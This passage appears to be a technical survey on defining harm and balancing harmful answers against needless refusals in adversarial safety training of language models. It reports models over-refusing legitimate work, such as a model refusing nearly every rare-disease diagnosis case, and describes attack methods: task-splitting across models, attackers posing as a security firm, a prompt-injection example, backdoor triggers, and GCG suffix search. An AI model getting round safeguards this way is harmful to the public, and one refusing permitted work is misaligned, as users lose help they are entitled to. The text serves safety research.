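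The attack success rate in this study measures only whether the exact word or sentence appeared, so a model that gave the same help in other words would count as safe. Someone also has to write the list, as Rezkellah and Dakhmouche acknowledge. Theirs includes "bomb", "grenade" and "massacre", but also "justice", "judgment", "discipline", "defendant" and "sentence", which a model needs to explain how a criminal trial works.

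## Deciding which outputs count as harmful

Every version of the minimax objective has to specify when the function $h(x,y)$ should mark a response as harmful. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche did this with a word list that included "justice" and "sentence". A better list or classifier would remove some errors but not all of them, because the harm a text does depends partly on things outside the text.

### The same answer for two readers

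A description of a weakness in a program is dual-use information, because it helps both the company that has to repair the weakness and an intruder who hopes to exploit it first. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a list of the cybersecurity work that its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 should and shouldn't block. One entry is penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone try to break into its own systems. A single step of such a test can look exactly like a step of a crime. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority.

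The function $h(x,y)$ has no place for either. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the people who send request $x$ mean harm. The answer is worth $b$ to each of the others, and each malicious reader does damage $c$ with it. Answering does more harm than good on average if

$$q\,c>(1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose one asker in 1,000 is malicious and each of the others gets a benefit $b$ from the answer, so the expected benefit is about $b$. If a malicious asker would do $500b$ of damage, the expected damage is $0.5b$, and answering looks reasonable. It no longer does if the damage would be $5{,}000b$, because the expected damage is then $5b$. Two developers could therefore agree on what the answer means and still label it differently, because they disagree about the fraction of askers who are malicious ($q$) or the damage they would do ($c$).

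Trainers can't reliably estimate $q$ from the request, because an attacker can lie in it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, using its coding tool against about thirty organisations and breaking into a few. They told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive tests. Labelling text by topic, as Cheng and colleagues do, avoids guessing about the asker, but it can give a textbook and a recipe the same label.

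### Harmless answers that add up

The same hackers split their operation into small tasks that each looked innocent, so a judge that saw only one exchange would have had little reason to flag it. Attackers can also split work between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a strong model do the difficult but innocent part of a task and a weak model do the easy but malicious part. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

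Governments face the same problem when they classify information. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allowed American officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Those officials can see the whole compilation, but an AI developer may see only one question from one account, while the rest come from other accounts or go to another company's model.

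Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that safety tests look for the wrong kind of success. The usual test asks whether an attacker forced the model to produce a forbidden output. An "inferential adversary" only wants to learn something, and will take any outputs that help. To measure this, they had a small model try to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry with help from a larger one, behind a filter that screened both questions and replies. If $p_0$ is the probability the small model gave the correct option beforehand and $p_1$ the probability afterwards, the leaked information is

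$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, also ninefold, scores only 0.02 because the asker still doesn't know the answer. An asker who was at 0.9 all along has learned nothing, whatever the larger model wrote.

With Mistral-7B as the small model, leakage on biology was 0.95 for an attack that asked a handful of innocent-looking related questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. The filter also flagged fewer exchanges per attack, 0.34 instead of 1.15. On chemistry the gap was smaller and not statistically significant, though with a different small model it was significant on both subjects. All of these results relied on an answer key, which real projects don't have.

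Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that limits this kind of leakage must make the model less useful, since legitimate users need the same facts. One of their defences returns a blank reply at random, more often when the worst-case leak is larger, regardless of whether a biology student or an attacker is asking.

### Harm compared with what

The leakage formula makes harm depend on what the asker already knew. Anthropic does something similar in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which starts from how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak today gets the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw. The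 model's output is the same in both cases, so a correct label from 2021 would now be wrong. (American secrecy rules take the other view, and a leak of the same information doesn't automatically declassify a document.)

A dispute in June 2026 depended on comparing a model's outputs with what weaker models could produce. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of the researchers' report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including competitors' models, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded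 that the bypass had produced only routine defensive work.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though others can repeat a comparison with public models. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms during ordinary coding.

### Why image classifiers were the easier case

Drawing on difficulties like these, Rando and colleagues argue more broadly that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They therefore warn that another decade may bring no meaningful progress.

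The lack of a precise definition of harm causes much of the remaining difficulty. Without a formula for harm, an attack algorithm has to use a substitute goal, such as making the reply begin with "Sure, I can help you with that". In early 2025, people still found better jailbreaks than automated searches did. Defenders also lose a kind of proof that was sometimes possible for image classifiers, where researchers could show that no change within the pixel limit would alter the label. Such a proof needs both a limit and a label. Evaluation is also difficult because companies update their commercial models without notice and one team often can't reproduce another's results.

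Rando and colleagues also consider the view that the problem should be easier for text than for image classification, because a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whereas an image classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. They answer that a model can convey such instructions in many ways, including in pieces. Their answer is strong for knowledge that can be broken into ordinary facts, but much weaker for something like a slur, which is either in the text or not.

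Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They argue that current benchmarks confuse what the developer wanted the model to do with whether an attack can change what it does. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure. If a developer never trained a model to avoid this, the model may do it without any attack and so appear less robust than it is. Ideas of harm also vary with culture and personal values, so a single overall score combines several disagreements about what counts as harmful.

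They suggest that more research should use goals a simple program can check, such as whether the output contains a slur, or whether an attacker can extract a secret key from a model trained to reveal it only after a hidden trigger phrase. Because the researchers planted the trigger, they know that a successful attack exists, so a search that doesn't find one has failed. The secret-key task would therefore be a useful test of the inner problem in minimax training, where nobody normally knows how close the search came to the worst case.

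Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that progress on a simplified task can create false confidence. People, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a request in the past tense or asking politely could defeat most leading models. Schwinn and colleagues also point out that text has an advantage, because a filter can check a language model's answer for signs of harm, whereas an image classifier's one-word output gave a filter nothing comparable to check.

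### When a program can check the result

Some attacks on language models have a clear test of success. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email) will read while working for someone else. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a particular address. The record of sent mail shows whether the agent did it. Computing $h$ here means checking that record, and everyone who checks it gets the same answer.

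Rando and colleagues agree that researchers can measure success directly in such cases, but they still count prompt injection among the hard problems. A good test needs a realistic environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build. Many studies therefore simulate one and go back to using a judge. The log also shows only the actions that someone thought to check for. Checking the log doesn't narrow the attacker's choices either, since there are as many ways to write the page as to write a jailbreak.

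### How often judges are right

When the output is an answer rather than an action, trainers usually rely on a judge model. Developers of these judges have generally reported high agreement with human raters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether that agreement holds when someone is attacking the model. (Leo Schwinn, who led the position paper on measurable objectives, is also the contact author of this one.)

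The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, using five methods of attack. One judge, a version of StrongREJECT, screened the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They rated each from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. A faulty recipe still counted if the model was trying to comply. Even by this broad standard, people found only 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints its two percentages the wrong way round, but the counts and the distribution of ratings fit 22%.)

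Four other judges, all from 2024, then classified a subset of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two conflicting figures for their average accuracy, 57% and 53%. Accuracy also varied a lot with the model under attack. On unaltered requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for the larger Gemma model.

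Changing the cut-off for "harmful" didn't help much. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a judge called JailJudge would score a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

The title overstates the result somewhat. People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the test left out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge gets right. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless example in the test, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. The study therefore shows that judges are poor at sorting outputs another judge has flagged. It can't show whether they do no better than chance on everything a model writes, or how much harmful text StrongREJECT missed. But an attack success rate is a count of flagged outputs, so accuracy on those outputs matters most for published results.

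Using several judges at once does not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. The paper reports that three of them had overall accuracies of 54%, 59% and 51%, but only 17%, 30% and 23% on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong.

The researchers propose a benchmark limited to the 41 requests that judges handled most consistently, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that rise is automatic, since the researchers ranked the requests by how well the judges had done on them. The benchmark would also steer research towards kinds of harm that are easy to recognise and away from subtler ones such as propaganda.

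### How optimisation uses a judge's mistakes

A judge can agree with people on almost every output and still be wrong about most of the outputs it flags. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 9 harmful outputs and about 50 harmless ones. It classifies about 95% of the outputs correctly, but only about 15% of those it flags are harmful.

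The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the judge's mistakes are to produce a false success. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times, and a standard evaluation records a success if the judge flags any of the outputs. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, an attack that produces 10,000 harmless outputs still has a 63% chance of being recorded as a success. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, a false success is almost certain.

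*A Coin Flip for Safety* found roughly this. On the smallest model, Best-of-N was the strongest attack by raw success rate, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were really harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of one. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged output gives a 22% chance of a real success, five give 71% and ten give 92%. Errors on the same request are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

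In minimax training, both players can exploit the judge's mistakes. An attacker rewarded for every flagged output can draw out harmless text that the judge wrongly flags. The defender then learns to avoid such text, which adds needless refusals without improving safety. The defender can also earn reward by producing harmful text that the judge passes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A defender trained against such a judge could learn to apologise and then comply, which would lower the measured attack success rate.

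There is little direct evidence of this in training. One of the five attacks used a judge's scores to guide its search, but neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently during the attacks. The clearest inflation came from the number of attempts. The study also didn't train any defenders. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence blocks whatever a judge flags and is then evaluated by the same judge, so it gets a perfect score by definition. Trainers who use the same judge for training and testing face a milder version of this risk.

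### OpenAI's attempt: grade the answer

OpenAI has tried to make $h$ depend less on guesses about the asker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts from a failure of OpenAI's older model o3. Given two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. Training had made its refusals depend on apparent intent, so a change of wording was enough to get the information.

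The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the response. One score, $s$, runs from 0 for a severe violation of a written policy to 1 for full compliance with it. Another, $u$, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful the response is, and a refusal can earn part of it by explaining itself and offering safe alternatives. The reward is

$$r=u\,s.$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has $u=1$ and $s=0$, a general overview has $u=0.6$ and $s=1$, and a refusal has $u=0$ and $s=1$. The overview scores 0.6 and the other two score zero. A model can therefore no longer score well by refusing everything, as it could when harm and usefulness were separate terms with a badly chosen weight.

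Under the policy, a response is harmful if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but specific instructions are not. Someone still has to decide how much detail an overview can include, and which readers to consider when judging whether the barrier is lower. The intermediate values of $s$ also matter, because an answer with slightly too much detail that gets $u=1$ and $s=0.7$ would earn 0.7, more than the safe overview. The user's intent matters only if they state a harmful purpose, in which case the model should refuse even information that the policy otherwise allows.

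Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in this part of their training. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and about equally safe answers to the others, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

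Failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high potential harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the models differ in many other ways. A yes-or-no $h$ would not measure this improvement. However, the prompts came from ordinary use, not from an adversary searching for the grader's mistakes. The reward also depends on only one prompt and one final answer, so it cannot detect a harmful project spread over several innocent questions.

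### Anthropic's attempt: list the uses

Anthropic's list for Fable 5 instead names each activity. It applies to classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests or answers, but trainers could use the same categories to label data for the model itself.

| Category | Reason for the category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
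| High-risk dual use | Dangerous, but routine for security professionals | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Mostly helps defenders | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

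This is more precise than sorting by topic. Writing malware and analysing it share a topic but fall at opposite ends of the table. The list also lets outsiders argue about particular cases. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software.

Other lines are less firm. Debugging is benign but debugging malware is prohibited, so the classifier has to identify the code's purpose. Finding vulnerabilities is high-risk if other widely available models can't find them and low-risk otherwise, so a competitor's release can change the correct label.

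Anthropic blocks requests when the classifier's result is uncertain. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would block many harmless requests. SC Media reported that public accounts from security researchers appeared to confirm that it did. The US order on classified information takes the opposite approach, requiring officials to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it.

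Anthropic has already changed some of its limits on what users can do. With Fable 5.1, it allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, although it kept a wide safety margin because the model is more capable. It also revised Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer benign requests. A company can make such changes by retraining a separate classifier. If it had used minimax training to build the old limits into the model, it would have to retrain the model to stop it from refusing work that is now allowed.

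## Weighing harmful answers against needless refusals

A model that refuses more requests prevents more harm but also turns away more legitimate users. Even with perfect labels, trainers would therefore have to choose $w$, the number of needless refusals that the objective counts as equal to one harmful answer.

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its model answers everything. A filter would catch all 100 but wrongly block 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 requests. If a harmful answer counts $w$ times as much as a needless refusal, the total penalty is $100w$ without the filter and 9,999 with it. When the two errors count equally ($w = 1$), the filter is about 100 times worse than no filter. It breaks even only when $w$ is about 100. If just 10 of the million requests were harmful, $w$ would have to be about 1,000.

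This is easy to miss when the objective uses rates instead of counts. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model answers and $B$ the share of benign ones. The filter lowers $H$ from 1 to 0 and $B$ from 1 to 0.99, so with $\lambda=1$ the objective $H-\lambda B$ improves by 0.99 and the filter looks excellent. But one harmful answer changes $H$ by 0.01, while one needless refusal changes $B$ by about 0.000001. Setting $\lambda=1$ therefore gives one harmful answer the same weight as 9,999 needless refusals, even if nobody intended that. Trainers who wanted $w=100$ would need $\lambda\approx100$.

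### Severe and mild harms

Suppose the trainers set $w$ at 1,000,000 for help with a biological weapon and at 5 for a crude insult. If all 100 harmful requests are about weapons, the filter prevents harm equivalent to 100 million needless refusals while causing 9,999, and even blocking all the traffic would be justified. If all 100 are requests for insults, the filter prevents harm equivalent to only 500 needless refusals, so it is worth having only if it wrongly blocks fewer than 500 benign requests, or 0.05% of them.

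A compromise of $w=100$ gets both cases wrong. With that weight, the filter for insults barely counts as worthwhile, although its needless refusals do 20 times as much harm as it prevents. For weapons, suppose the filter missed one request and a stricter setting would catch it but cause 10,000 more needless refusals. The stricter setting would not count as worthwhile at a weight of 100, although the trainers would have accepted a hundred times as many refusals to catch that request.

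Developers can weight each kind of harm differently, and in effect Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. To make false alarms less disruptive, it passed blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. It later revised the biology classifier using rules that describe benign uses in more detail, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its tests. A classifier that better separates harmful queries from benign ones can reduce one type of error without increasing the other, which changing the weights cannot do.

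The handover didn't always work as described. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) logged 1,945 refusals and found that no other model took over in any of them. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused nearly every case, while the other three models tested refused none.

### A worst case against an average

The two terms of the minimax objective also weight rare prompts differently. For each harmful request, the harmful term uses the prompt that best elicits a harmful answer, however few people would think of it. The benign term is usually an average over ordinary conversations, so a question that one user in a million asks gets a millionth of the weight.

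Suppose toxicologists send one request in 1,000. A model that refuses all of them loses 0.1 percentage points of benign performance. If refusing them lowers worst-case harm from 5% to 4%, the objective with $\lambda=1$ improves by 0.9 percentage points, and training favours a model that is useless to toxicologists.

Some evidence suggests that this happens with existing defences. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two that add protective text to the prompt. Both kept refusals below 1% on average across science, mathematics and coding questions. But on XSTest, a set of benign prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points from the undefended model's 12%.

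Trainers could make the objective more symmetrical by adding a second adversary that searches for legitimate requests the model refuses. Some games between an attacker and a defender already reward the defender for complying with benign prompts. But the search would concentrate on requests near the boundary between legitimate and harmful, where labels are least reliable. Almost any model that refuses some harmful requests will also refuse a benign one that looks nearly the same, so the highest refusal rate on any benign prompt could be close to 100% however good the model is. The average refusal rate over difficult benign prompts seems a more usable target.

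### Caps, floors and multipliers

Instead of fixing an exchange rate, trainers can cap harm at some level $\tau$ and maximise benign performance under the cap:

$$\max_\theta B(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\theta)\le\tau.$$

Here $H(\theta)$ can be the worst case or an average. The reverse is to set a floor $b$ for benign performance and minimise harm:

$$\min_\theta H(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(\theta)\ge b.$$

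Take the earlier example of a lenient model (60% harm, benign performance of 0.95), a careful one (20%, 0.80) and one that refuses everything. A 25% cap on harm selects the careful model, but a 10% cap selects the one that refuses everything. A floor of 0.90 on benign performance selects the lenient model, despite its 60% harm. Using both limits, as Cheng and colleagues do, avoids these outcomes, but a 10% cap and a 0.90 floor together would rule out all three models.

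A cap is easier to explain and check than an exchange rate, but gradient descent can't enforce one directly. The standard method adds a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\mu$ that training adjusts along with the model:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\big[-B(\theta)+\mu\,(H(\theta)-\tau)\big].$$

This is also a minimax problem, but the opponent chooses a single number instead of a prompt. If harm is above the cap, the opponent can increase the objective without limit by raising $\mu$. If harm is below the cap, the opponent's best choice is $\mu=0$, and only benign performance affects the objective. The model must therefore keep harm within the cap to minimise the objective. When $H$ is a worst case over attacks, the model has two opponents, one choosing the attack and the other choosing $\mu$.

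The algorithm measures harm after each update and moves $\mu$ in proportion to the distance from the cap. Suppose the cap is 5%, $\mu$ starts at 1, and each percentage point of excess harm adds 0.1. Harm of 25% raises $\mu$ to 3. The heavier penalty brings harm down to 10%, still above the cap, so $\mu$ rises to 3.5. When harm reaches 3%, $\mu$ falls only to 3.3, so the penalty remains heavier than necessary. The model may become too cautious, then too lenient as $\mu$ drops, and keep alternating between the two.

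The multiplier does save trainers from having to guess how to weigh harmful answers against benign performance. If training converges, $\mu$ measures how much benign performance falls as the cap tightens. At $\mu=3.3$, tightening the cap by one percentage point would reduce benign performance by about 3.3 points. Trainers who find that loss unreasonable can loosen the cap.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

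In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference alignment, trainers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a multiplier to this method. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

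Their first constraint required every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning offered no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, which is a much weaker constraint. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. They included a constant that can tighten the limit, but it still applies to an average.

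After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round used new data and the last two added prompts from people trying to elicit harmful responses. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value often has the same solution. The advantage may therefore come from varying the weight during training, or from finding a value that wasn't among the seven tested.

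*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the method as more complex and less stable than standard RLHF, because trainers have to fit two scoring models and then adjust the language model and the multiplier together.

Later methods change different parts of this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably satisfies its constraint. This protects against an unlucky sample of data, but an adversary doesn't choose prompts at random from the same source. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which deals more directly with the case of one terrible answer among 99 harmless ones. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while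 the model generates text, without changing its weights. An operator could adjust the balance without retraining, but anyone running an open-weight model could leave the adjustment out.

Other papers change the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the multiplier during training but keeps it within a bounded range. Once the multiplier reaches the top of that range, it acts as a fixed weight, and a model can exceed the cap on harm if the gain in helpfulness is large enough. The language-model test used Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards.

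### How over-refusal is measured

Over-refusal benchmarks consist of legitimate requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused on three benign benchmarks and on HarmBench, where refusing is correct. Except in the second row, it counts only refusals that the model wrote itself.

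| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, including classifier blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

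XSTest no longer distinguishes these models because it is too easy, but the other two benign benchmarks, FalseReject and OR-Bench-Hard, still do. Haiku 4.5 refuses both harmful and benign requests most often, but the trade-off differs between models. Gemini 3 Flash refuses about as many FalseReject prompts as Opus 5 does without its separate classifier, but many more harmful ones. That classifier causes about three quarters of Opus 5's needless refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, so retraining the model wouldn't remove them.

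The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A search for typical refusal openings would have put GPT-5 mini's rate across all the prompts at 32.8% instead of 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers. Partial refusals also complicate the count. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary safety fine-tuning raised full refusals on a difficult part of OR-Bench from 26% to 40%. The paper's own method kept them to 30%, but the model also partly refused nearly 10% of the prompts. Those replies were typically over 2,000 characters long, and some may have been useful.

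Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows a trade-off within one model. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the model refused 0% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects and responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful ones. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's claude.ai site, it refused 0.34% and responded harmlessly to 99.53%. At these rates, adding the system prompt would prevent about five harmful answers across the million requests above and add about 3,400 needless refusals, or roughly 700 for each harmful answer prevented. The true ratio is probably lower, since most ordinary requests aren't about sensitive subjects.

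Anthropic ran those tests without its production classifiers. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, was run with such safeguards active. It recorded refusals on 41% of its items for Fable 5.1 and 80% for Fable 5. Anthropic's system attributed nearly all of these refusals to restrictions on cyber content. Of the 20 models tested, only Claude models refused in this way.

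The choice of requests can therefore matter more than the choice of model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no handover to another model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right, because most sessions don't involve either subject.

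Wording also affects how often a model refuses. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of a set of biology research prompts in their original framing and 86.7% in another framing.

### A production classifier

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system had a very low refusal rate.

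A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, checks every conversation as the model writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Both stages evaluate the request and the answer together. The previous generation checked them separately, and attackers got past it by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

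In most of their comparisons, the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how many attacks got through. This amounts to requiring a minimum level of performance on benign requests and minimising harm subject to that requirement.

To test complete systems, they paid people to look for a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about these weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

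| System | Traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The reduction in cost is large and clear, but the drop in refusals is less impressive than it first appears. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from the 0.38% originally published for the first generation to 0.05%. Compared with the version of the older system in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

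The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Nobody reports how many of the refused queries were harmful. At that rate, the system would block 500 of every million requests. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 blocks would be mistakes, and the system would break even if one harmful answer counted as much as four needless refusals. The filter with a 1% error rate would break even only if one harmful answer counted as much as 100 needless refusals.

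Even with an average this low, a few users could be blocked often. If one request in 1,000 involved advanced biology or chemistry, and all 500 blocks fell on those requests, half of them would be blocked. The paper doesn't break down the production figure by subject, but it mentions that the probe alone flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

Red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break by hand, but much weaker evidence that it is safer than the earlier systems. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the two-classifier system, and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would find at most one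 vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%.

A universal jailbreak may also exist even if testers fail to find one. The paid testers found none that fully broke the two-classifier system either, but outside experts later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic judged its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, but Amazon researchers later bypassed them.

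## Searching for the worst prompt or internal perturbation

Human testers can spend hundreds of hours attacking a finished system, but minimax training needs new attacks throughout, so the search for each one can take only seconds or minutes.

An exact search is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and adding a suffix is only one way to change a prompt. Aiming directly at harm is also slow, because a judge would have to read sampled answers to every candidate prompt. Most methods therefore fix one harmful answer $\hat y$ for each request $x$ in advance and look for the change $\delta$ that makes this answer most likely:

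$$\delta^\star=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta).$$

The methods differ mainly in $T(x)$, the set of changes the adversary may make. A model can become perfectly robust to the changes in $T(x)$ and remain vulnerable to others. In the earlier example, the model complied with 30% of past-tense requests and 60% of requests with a suffix. If the training adversary can only add suffixes, and training reduces the 60% to zero, the worst case is still 30%.

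### Suffixes, embeddings and activations

The first of these methods to work well on language models was R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench* (2024). Its adversary appends arbitrary tokens to the prompt. The search algorithm, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries them, and keeps those that make the harmful answer more likely. One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

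To save time, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually. At each of 500 training steps, the algorithm drew eight attacks from the pool, ran five more rounds of GCG on each against the current model, and then updated the model. It restarted a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The loss combined cross-entropy on a fixed refusal, cross-entropy on ordinary conversations, and the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ on the harmful answer, which approaches zero as that answer becomes unlikely.

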